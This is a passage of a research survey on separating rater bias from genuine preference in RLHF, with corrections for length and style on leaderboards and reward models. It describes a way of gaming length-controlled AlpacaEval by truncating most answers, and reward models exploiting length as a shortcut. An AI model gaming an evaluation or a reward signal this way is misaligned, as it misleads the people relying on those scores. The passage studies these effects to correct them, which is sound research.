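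Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics, since one can always move the content of a physical theory from its laws into its starting conditions, or add a complication that changes no prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that such choices are harmless in physics, because it doesn't matter which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions. The choice does matter with preferences, because two explanations that predict the same behavior can lead an AI system to do opposite things. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, which is a different task from predicting what people will do.

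People's answers about what they want are also behavior, and reading them as sincere and accurate is already an assumption about the planner. The decision process itself could provide different evidence. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She might want the money and be estimating her odds from the cards, or she might want Bob to win and be judging from his confidence that he will. Two different calculations lead to the same action. To use that difference, an observer has to know what the variables in the calculation stand for, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

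People can judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Correct assumptions can help a lot. In a toy example with two raters, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers the right preferences without knowing who cast which vote, because it assumes the right model of how both raters behave.

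A wrong assumption about a person's bias can be worse than no assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper early, underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that assumes the student gives too much weight to the short term might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

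Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behavior. They assumed that people plan in the same way on similar tasks, but this is not enough by itself, because the reversed reward still fits the behavior. They therefore also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows what they want on some tasks. In simulations, learning the planner helped somewhat, but errors in the neural network that imitated the planner outweighed the gain.

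Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out the reversed reward, but it separates shared bias from preference poorly because it favors the explanation with the least error. In the example with raters A and B, that again means treating the entire shared tendency as preference. Keeping the starting model's rate treats all of it as bias.

### Available anchors

Using the starting model's attribute rate as the anchor requires no new data, but it assumes that this rate was right before anyone voted. Ferrara and colleagues call the rate an accident of pretraining, and raters may also have influenced it. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on answers that raters chose, as Ferrara and colleagues did for their test on real length preferences. If raters favor long answers, such a model may already write longer ones.

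A target rate replaces that accident with a stated goal, such as using women's names in half of all signatures. The change in reward needed to reach it is

c = β × (log-odds of the target rate − log-odds of the current rate)

For a model that uses woman-coded names 96.7% of the time, with β = 0.1, reaching 50% requires a change of −0.34. Ferrara and colleagues tried this correction on models that DPO had already biased, using pairs of the models' own answers under different names and no votes. The exact correction only reached about 0.74 because training ended too early. After they adjusted for this, the probability of woman-coded names fell from 0.96 to 0.50, and that of black-coded names from 0.99 to 0.47. When they aimed for 0.3 or 0.7 instead, they came within 0.07. In principle, all of these models are equally compatible with the original votes.

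A target rate assumes that the attribute has a correct frequency, which is plausible for names but not for length. The designer must also decide how to measure that frequency. The small starting model assigned black-coded names a probability of 0.52, but 79% of the signed answers it wrote had one. The two figures differ because the sampling method discards unlikely word fragments. Many black-coded names are kept because they share an opening such as "La" or "De", while white-coded names mostly have separate openings, so more of them are discarded.

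Votes from trusted raters can separate true preference from bias if those raters are known to have zero bias. Suppose a trusted rater picks the option with the attribute 60% of the time on the same pairs as A and B. The attribute is then worth 0.4, which leaves biases of 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this method but leave it for future work. Ordinary votes can't confirm that the trusted raters are unbiased, so other evidence is needed. The method also needs a fair number of trusted votes. With 200, the standard error of the 0.4 estimate is about 0.14, and an error of that size changes the trained model's odds by a factor of four at β = 0.1.

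Using a separate quality measure as the anchor, as Zhang and colleagues did with correctness scores, requires assuming that the measure includes any value the attribute itself has. Even with perfect control over the rest of the response, as in the two versions of the letter with identical text, votes reveal only the sum of the attribute's reward and the rater's bias.

Checking answers against the truth can catch some errors without relying on raters' opinions. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and correctness is what matters, the preference is a mistake. This is a version of Shah and colleagues' assumption that the observer knows what people want on some tasks. To correct votes on other questions, one must also assume that the same bias applies there, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption because people may use different shortcuts in different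 areas. Knowing which answer is correct also tells us which should score higher but not by how much, so it only partly determines the size of a bias.

The last anchor is the rater's own later judgment, made with more time or after seeing how the advice turned out. If rater B later picks the attribute 73% of the time instead of 88%, this anchor counts the drop of 1 in log-odds as bias and the remaining 1 as preference. It assumes that the later judgment is free of bias, so any bias that remains in it is counted as preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which researchers argued for a particular answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational. A later judgment may therefore depend on what the rater heard in between.

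## Deciding which tendencies count as bias

Votes can't separate a bias that all raters share from a real preference, so someone has to decide how much of the shared tendency to subtract. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that can't be made from the labels, and they say the same about choosing which attributes to declare. The method can remove a preference for safety warnings as easily as a preference for certain names. A developer therefore needs a reason for calling a tendency an error, and that reason depends on what the raters are there to do.

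### Three roles for raters

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. A rater is wrong when they depart from what the designers would have said, and the designers may overrule any vote they disagree with. The designers should choose raters who tend to agree with them, test them against the designers' own answers, and drop anyone whose answers differ too much. OpenAI's researchers worked roughly this way on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote the instructions, settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

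In the evidence role, raters know something that the designers don't. Designers who disagree with a vote then have a reason to reconsider, and they need better evidence to set it aside. What counts as an error depends on what the votes are evidence of:

- If the question is factual, such as whether a medication dose is correct, a rater errs by getting it wrong. Developers should choose experts, and agreement among them is a useful check.
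- If the question is what a community finds offensive, a rater who honestly reports an unusual view has made no error. The error lies in a pool of raters that doesn't resemble the community. Developers should recruit a representative sample and record the share of votes on each side. Removing raters who disagree would destroy the information they are trying to collect.

In the authority role, the raters' decision counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's does. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. A group might acquire it if the developer selects its members at random, or so that they represent the population, and agrees to be bound by their decision. These raters can misread the question or give an answer that no reasonable reading allows, but they can get little else wrong. Agreement tests make no sense here, and designers who overrule the group defeat its purpose.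 Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The election result is a matter of fact, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether the model refuses.

The votes leave open how much a signature should be worth, and the raters' role determines how to set that value. Raters A and B in the previous section favored a signature by 1 and 2 in log-odds. If they are extending the judgment of designers who think names shouldn't matter, the signature is worth 0 and the whole tendency is bias. If they are a panel with authority, the panel's average of 1.5 is the target, and only departures from it count as rater deviations. If they are providing evidence, the developer needs a separate source, such as a survey of the community, to estimate how far off they are.

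Real projects often mix the roles. Coyne describes a 2022 project at Anthropic that let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them for agreement, which fits the evidence role. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the raters, which mixed the researchers' judgment into the evidence. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the instructions didn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own views or the public's. Raters who understood the job differently would vote differently, and a model of rater bias could misclassify their disagreement as a difference in bias.

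### A preference for length in three settings

Suppose raters pick the longer of two answers 62% of the time on each of three tasks: explaining how to take a medicine, fixing a bug in code, and writing to someone whose father has just died. Coyne doesn't discuss length, but this preference counts as a bias under some of his roles and not under others.

| Role | Medical explanation | Code fix | Message to a grieving person |
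|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Bias if the developer wants short explanations | Bias if the developer wants small changes | Bias if the developer wants short messages |
| Evidence | Bias if the extra text is wrong, or makes the dose harder to find | Bias if the shorter fix works just as well | Bias if bereaved people want something shorter |
| Authority | Not bias | Not bias | Not bias |

In the extension role, whether a tendency counts as bias depends only on what the developer wants. In the authority role, the preference stands in all three cases. Only the evidence role requires examining each task separately, and the people or tests that could settle the question differ from task to task.

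Coyne advises choosing the role according to the kind of standard that applies. He recommends the evidence role where there is a fact to find or where a community's views set the standard. He allows the extension or authority role where reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter.

Whether raters are right to prefer the longer medical explanation is mostly a factual matter. If it warns that the medicine is dangerous with alcohol, they are right, and subtracting their preference could train the model to leave the warning out. If it just gives the dose three times in different words, the preference is an error even if every rater shares it. A pharmacist could tell the developer which is the case. The developer's taste for brevity would not be enough reason to overrule the raters.

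Running tests is a better way to check the code fix than asking raters. If a five-line fix and a forty-line fix both pass, the choice between them is largely a matter of style. Coyne favors extension for style because developers have a legitimate interest in how their own products behave. A developer who wants small changes can therefore subtract the preference for length without claiming that the raters were mistaken. But if the longer fix also handles a case that the tests left out, which fix is better is again a factual question.

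No test can check whether a condolence message is good. Coyne would let developers choose between an excited and a neutral tone, but he treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a question about community standards, and condolences seem closer to the second case. If so, the raters' votes are evidence of what bereaved people want. If a sample of bereaved people also picks the longer message 62% of the time, there is no bias to subtract. If they pick it only 45% of the time, the raters have overstated its appeal by about 0.7 log-odds.

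Subtracting the same amount for length on every prompt therefore makes sense as an expression of the developer's taste, but it is unlikely to be the right correction for error in all three settings. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment for each quality, such as correctness or verbosity, and giving each its own role. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same question about roles.

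### Preference purification

Economists have had a similar argument about consumers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The way the question was put is hardly a good reason to value a mug twice as highly, so at least one of these values seems mistaken, but we can't tell from the difference whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

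Preference purification means working out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and using that as the measure of what is good for them. The argument for it starts from cases where simply respecting people's choices is impossible. In an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, and can't just follow the customers' choices, because those depend on the display. Asking what the customers would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control seems to protect them from mistakes while still respecting their judgment.

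Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a statistical method for doctors to correct for bias in a patient's stated preferences. A patient might be unconscious, for example, but have given inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model of those answers that includes a dislike of losses and a tendency to distort probabilities, sets those two parameters to their unbiased values, and uses the rest of the model to choose a treatment. Fitting a coefficient for length to raters' choices and then setting it to zero corrects for bias in the same way.

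Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's consistent preferences. They argue that psychology offers no evidence for such an agent. Theories of attention explain both the choice of cake and the choice of fruit by the extra weight people give to whatever they notice. Calling one pattern of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

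They also argue that perfect reasoning might not remove the inconsistency. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. Their imagined SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what it would do to his health, but those facts may not determine which option is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

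Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying one energy supplier more than another charges for exactly the same product. Those options can be ranked by price regardless of what the customer thinks, but there is no comparable way to rank cake and fruit.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can infer a preference without supposing an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can reasonably conclude that he would really rather have the fruit. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that as well. Hausman therefore needs some reason to treat the regret in front of the mirror as better evidence of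 what Joe prefers.

Thoma (2021) has a better reply in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. She agrees that people often have no complete, consistent ranking hidden in their minds. But they do have desires about the attributes of things, such as taste, health and cost, and they can choose badly by the standard of those desires. She defends a test from the economist Douglas Bernheim, which counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information they had, and chose differently because of it. For instance, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat.

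After discarding such mistakes, the approach ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Where the remaining choices conflict, as Joe's do, it leaves the ranking open. This version avoids the objection because it doesn't assume that every inconsistency hides a true preference, but it leaves many comparisons undecided.

Bernheim's test would work well on raters. Suppose a rater picks the longer answer because it seems to cover more, but its second half repeats the first. A researcher could point this out and ask again. If the rater switches, the original vote was a mistake. If the rater still prefers the longer answer because the repetition makes it easier to follow, there is no mistake to correct, though a developer might still want shorter answers. In a parallel to the mug experiment, choosing between two options and valuing them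 one at a time can produce systematically different rankings, so a conflict between raters' votes and their scores doesn't show which is biased.

Unlike consumers, however, raters mostly judge answers for other people. If bereaved people dislike long messages, it hardly matters what the raters would have preferred after perfect reasoning. The objection from Infante and colleagues therefore applies mainly to corrections that try to recover what raters would have chosen without bias. It doesn't apply to corrections based on facts or on what users say they want.

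Infante and colleagues also don't object to a more modest practice they call regularization, in which an analyst adjusts inconsistent data to fit a useful model without claiming to have found the person's true preferences. A developer who subtracts a length preference simply to get shorter answers could defend the decision in the same way.

### Judgments without a preference

Some votes may not express any preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues, drawing on research into opinion surveys. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

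Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Constructed preferences shift with context but still carry some information. Other inconsistencies are measurement artifacts, caused for example by misreading the task. Genuine preferences should stay roughly the same over time and across wordings of the same question.

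The study looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. PRISM contains people's ratings of language models' replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs from PRISM and 36% from PluriHarms.

Similar items can deserve different scores, so the researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once and given it scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

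The 57% covers only ratings that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so it is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depends heavily on content. A changing score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because there is supposedly nothing to have a preference about, while a changing score for a reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model counts as a constructed preference. The study reports that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes, but this almost follows from the definitions.

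The evidence on wording is more direct. For three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

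Non-attitudes matter for bias because raters with no view still have to pick an answer. If they guess at random, they only pull the vote toward 50%. Suppose 30% of raters have no view and the others pick the shorter answer 60% of the time. With random guessing, the shorter answer wins 57% of the votes. But if the raters without a view pick the longer answer 80% of the time because it looks more thorough, the shorter answer gets 48% and loses. Correcting for this would be easier to justify than most corrections, since these raters had no preference for the developer to overrule.

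Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking for unstable judgments while collecting the data. Developers can repeat some items in a later session, reword them, change the order of the responses, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Repeating even a small subset would help. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, use constructed preferences with caution, and fix the task where it produced artifacts.

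These checks can't detect a stable bias. A rater who always favors longer responses will pass all of them. So will two raters who consistently interpret "helpful" in different ways, one looking for information and the other for emotional support.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change which values the data represent. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores could come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the filter makes the data stricter, and a developer should be ready to defend the added strictness as well as the gain in consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues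 leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### Who should decide

Developers make the decision by default, since they write the instructions and choose the correction. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". This makes it clear who is responsible if the model causes harm, but it also means that a few people at a company decide for everyone who uses the model. Coyne warns against a developer claiming to follow experts or the public while keeping control by choosing the raters, because this appears to shift responsibility that the developer still has.

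Operators of public leaderboards face the same decision when they choose which style features to adjust for. MedArena's model of clinicians' votes included citations alongside length and formatting. Subtracting the effect of citations would treat them as mere style, although a clinician may have good reason to trust an answer that gives its sources. Unlike a developer training a single model, operators can publish both the adjusted and the unadjusted rankings and let readers choose.

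The raters themselves could also decide which of their tendencies are biases, after they have had time to reflect. The statistician Leonard Savage once reconsidered his own preferences in this way. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these choices violated his own theory of rational choice. He then rewrote both problems as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that, in both, his choice affected the prizes on only the same 11 tickets. After thinking about those 11, he reversed his second preference and concluded that he had corrected an error.

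Infante and colleagues reply that Savage might have reversed the first preference instead if he had reflected differently. Reflection is therefore good for exposing a misunderstanding, such as failing to notice that an answer repeats itself, but less reliable for deciding how much a rater should value length.

The people affected by a model's answers have a strong claim to decide what counts as bias when the question is what they need. Coyne draws on the argument that outsiders often can't foresee how a decision will harm people in a different position. This favors asking a wide variety of people, even if the sample isn't proportional to the population. But users may like answers that don't help them. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment rather than what benefits them in the long run.

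A representative panel best suits questions that no facts can settle. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative writes principles, and a language model applies them when judging responses. A similar panel could decide whether to count a preference for hedged answers as a bias. Jury learning, a method from 2022, predicts each rater's judgment separately, then lets the developer choose which groups count and in what proportions. This makes the choice of jury explicit but leaves it with the developer, so raters have less authority than the name suggests.

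### When a minority's values look like error

All of these candidates could misclassify a minority's values as bias. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which people with varied backgrounds and politics judged whether posts were toxic. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in the African American English dialect as toxic. The average judgment therefore depends on who is in the pool, though these associations don't prove which ratings are right.

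Suppose 85% of raters don't speak the dialect and mark a harmless post in it as toxic 60% of the time. The other 15% speak it and mark the post as toxic 10% of the time. The pool as a whole marks the post as toxic 52.5% of the time, so the majority verdict is wrong. In log-odds, the average rater is close to 0, the non-speakers deviate from that average by about 0.4, and the speakers deviate by about −2.2. A method that treats distance from the average as bias would score the speakers as more than five times as biased as the non-speakers, even though the speakers understand the post best.

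Coyne traces this kind of failure to a confusion of roles. Whether a post is offensive is a question about a community's standards, or one for a body with authority to decide, but developers often use procedures suited to extension. They remove raters who disagree with the rest, or treat their votes as noise and average them out. He suggests that developers may need to give some groups extra weight. Majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but speakers of a minority dialect may lose every vote about how they talk.

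Developers can't simply protect every minority view. Raters who score high on a scale of racist beliefs may also be a minority, and few developers would want to give extra weight to their tolerance of anti-Black language. Discounting their votes is a moral judgment that developers can't derive from a statistical model of bias. Before applying a correction, developers can at least work out which groups' votes it would discount most and ask people in those groups why they voted as they did.

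## Correcting for length and formatting

Anyone who decides that raters' taste for long or heavily formatted answers shouldn't count still has to remove its effect from the scores. This is easiest on public leaderboards, which only rank finished models. Reward models are harder to correct because any bias left in the reward also shapes the language model trained on it.

### Style control on leaderboards

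Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models by ratings from a Bradley-Terry regression. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style to this regression in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024). They did this in the usual way, multiplying the difference between the two answers on each style feature by a coefficient b.

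The correction used four style features: the answer's length in tokens and the number of headers, lists and bold passages in it. The length difference between answers A and B is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

The regression estimates the ratings and the coefficients together. Suppose the length coefficient b is 1. A model whose answers are twice as long as its rival's, and which wins 60% of the time, leads by 0.41 log-odds, and length accounts for 0.33 of that. Its adjusted lead is about 0.07, which corresponds to winning 52% of the time.

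On the real votes, length had a much larger effect than the formatting features. The adjustment moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

In 2025, Arena added sentiment control, which also adjusts for an answer's tone and number of emojis. A Gemini model sorted the answers into five categories of tone, from very negative to very positive. A positive tone helped a model win even when the regression left out formatting, and a neutral or negative tone hurt it. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

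The raw win rates show why it is hard to subtract the effect of tone. Against neutral answers, very positive ones win 64% of the time and very negative ones win 54%. Arena suggests this is probably because some visitors ask for abuse ("Roast me") and vote for the models that comply. For those prompts, a harsh tone is part of doing the task well. A coefficient that is the same for every prompt can't separate this prompt-specific preference from a general taste for emotional writing.

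Length is also confounded with quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and they hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality. If models write more on the topics they handle best, the length coefficient includes some of the value of that better performance, and the leaderboard subtracts it from the score of every model that writes long answers.

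Regressions of this kind were still in use in 2026, on MedArena and the French leaderboard among others.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The AlpacaEval benchmark replaces Arena's visitors with an AI judge. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The bias to remove is therefore the AI judge's rather than human raters'. The benchmark's designers originally did not correct for length because the human preferences they analyzed also favored longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, however, it turned out that developers could raise their scores considerably by making their models wordier.

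Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction. The models it first ranked are now obsolete, but researchers still used its adjusted win rate to test several of the later methods below. The regression for model m against the baseline, marked 0, is

log-odds that m wins = (θₘ − θ₀) + φₘ × tanh(length difference / s) + (ψₘ − ψ₀) × dₓ

Here θ is a model's overall strength and s is the standard deviation of the length difference. The coefficient φₘ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on model m depend on length. The tanh function levels off, so a very large length difference has only slightly more effect than a large one. In the last term, dₓ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ allows the effect of difficulty to vary by model.

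To correct a model's score, Dubois and colleagues fit the regression and set the length term to zero. They then recompute the probability of winning on each instruction and average the results. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 60% against B, then B scores 40% against A.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's visitors favor length too, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had favored length more than people do, but it doesn't show that the correction removed all of the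 bias.

The correction improved consistency much less for some models. For Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers fell only from 15 points to 12. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because concise answers can leave out something useful.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The short answers lose, and the regression attributes their losses to length. With the length term set to zero, it then predicts that the model would have won. When GPT-4's answers were altered this way, their raw win rate was 3.7%, but their corrected win rate was 25.9%.

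To guard against this manipulation, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φₘ. The regression then attributes losses to the model's weakness first, and only the remaining losses to length. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of honest entries. When weakness and brevity explain the same losses equally well, the penalty determines which explanation the regression uses. A penalty on rater biases would similarly determine how much of a shared tendency counts as preference.

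### What an equal-length comparison removes

The corrected win rate is meant to show what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. But one could equalize their lengths by cutting repetition or a useful example from the longer answer, or by adding padding or an example to the shorter one. These edits would lead to different verdicts, and the regression doesn't distinguish between them because it only estimates how verdicts vary with length, on average, across existing answers.

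Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, a variable through which a model indirectly affects the verdict. The model also affects the verdict directly, through the quality of its answers. The correction is meant to keep the direct effect and remove the indirect one. But the two are hard to separate when an answer is longer because it covers more, since the length term then includes the value that the extra content usually adds.

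For example, suppose 300 extra words gain 0.3 log-odds from a bias toward sheer bulk, and they usually contain useful material worth another 0.6. The regression finds that 300 words are worth 0.9 and subtracts all of it:

| What the extra 300 words contain | True value | Observed lead | Corrected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| The usual amount of useful material | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
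| Twice the usual amount | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Every corrected lead is 0.6 below the true value. Answers of the same length keep their correct order, but long answers as a group rank too low against short ones. The corrected score measures how good an answer is for its length rather than its overall quality. To remove only the bias toward length, a developer would need to estimate that bias, the 0.3, separately, perhaps from votes on padded and unpadded versions of the same answer.

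### Separate outputs for length and quality

The simplest way to correct a reward model for length is to subtract a fixed amount for every character or token. The right amount is hard to choose because reward models use different scales. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried a common setting of 0.001 per character on several reward models. This penalty did not change how easily longer answers could raise the scores of Eurus-RM-7b, and in other cases the corrected reward favored short answers.

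ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, instead learns the adjustment during training. It works as follows:

1. The reward model gets two output layers in place of one. Both read the same internal representation of the response, and one produces a length score while the other produces a quality score.
2. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the raters' votes, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.
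3. An extra training term rewards the length score for correlating with length and penalizes the quality score for doing so.
4. After training, the developer discards the length score and optimizes the language model against the quality score alone.

If raters choose longer answers partly because they are long, the length score can capture that preference so that the quality score does not. Huang and colleagues report that ODIN reduced the correlation between its quality score and length to zero.

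ODIN assumes that true quality has no linear correlation with length. If longer answers are better on average, the extra term moves some of the credit for their quality into the score that the developer discards. Zero correlation also doesn't rule out a length bias. A reward that rises up to 300 words and then falls at the same rate could have no overall correlation with length, yet still push a language model toward 300-word answers.

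### Calibration after training

Huang and colleagues correct the scores of a finished reward model, without new votes or retraining. They assume that

reward model's score = calibrated reward + bias(length)

where the bias can be any smooth function of length. They estimate it from the average score of responses of about the same length. Suppose a 400-word response scores 2.0 and a 150-word response to the same prompt scores 1.2. If responses of around 400 words average 1.5 and those of around 150 words average 0.5, the calibrated rewards are 0.5 and 0.7, and the shorter response wins.

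The full method replaces simple averages with locally weighted regression. For each response, it selects a fixed fraction of the data, those responses closest in length, and fits a straight line to their scores, giving the closest ones the most weight. The line's value at the response's length is the estimated bias. The method then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Because each length gets its own line, the curve can bend. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

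The method relies on the strong assumption that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. Huang and colleagues note that this fails if, for example, every prompt asks for a concise answer. They therefore add a multiplier that sets the fraction of the estimated bias to subtract, from 0 to 1, but you can't determine the right value from the scores alone.

On RewardBench, calibration raised 33 reward models' accuracy at picking the better of two responses by an average of 2.93 points. Applying a fixed length penalty before calibration raised the gain to 3.11 points. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. But always picking the shorter response would score 60% on RewardBench, so any method that reduces the reward for length has an advantage on this test. The average gain was largest when calibration subtracted 1.4 times the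 estimated bias.

A more practical test used calibrated rewards to train language models. Reward models scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair for DPO. With one of the reward models, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model from 41.8% to 51.4%. It also shortened the model's average answer from 2,404 characters to 1,867, slightly shorter than before DPO. DPO without calibration lowered the model's average score on eight standard benchmarks from 62.7 to 60.5, while DPO with calibration lowered it to 61.9.

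### Learning the length curve during training

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* also lets the effect of length follow a curve, but uses the curve to retrain the reward model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model, leaving its length bias in place. They then train a small neural network, given only the length of each response, to produce a value that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, they train the reward model to predict the raters' votes while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the small network's output. In this last stage, they alternate between training the two models, eight steps at a time, so the curve adjusts as the reward model changes.

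The small network's curve can take almost any shape, so removing its correlation with the reward is more demanding than removing a linear correlation. The average reward at each length is the function of length that correlates best with the reward, so if even that function has no correlation, the average reward must be the same at every length. Post-hoc calibration aims for the same result, and both methods would remove any real advantage that longer answers have on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this concern, since people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

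The fitted reward curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

The correction changed which votes the reward model predicted correctly. The table shows its accuracy on held-out comparisons, using Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model:

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where people chose the longer response | Pairs where people chose the shorter response |
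|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Bias Fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Zhao and colleagues think the more even accuracy shows that the model no longer uses length as a shortcut. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains on one kind of pair offset the losses on the other. People chose the longer response in 58% of the pairs, but the table can't show how often they had good reason to.

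After DPO with each reward model's labels, the language model trained with Bias Fitting had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2% against the starting model's answers, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary reward model and 58.9% for ODIN. Its answers were also much shorter, averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 and 244 for the other two. However, the length-controlled win rate gives no credit for length, so it would tend to understate the loss if a reward model had removed useful detail along with the padding. The uncorrected win rate doesn't have this problem, and it also rose, from 61.7% with the ordinary reward model to 67.3% with Bias Fitting.

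### Hiding which response is longer

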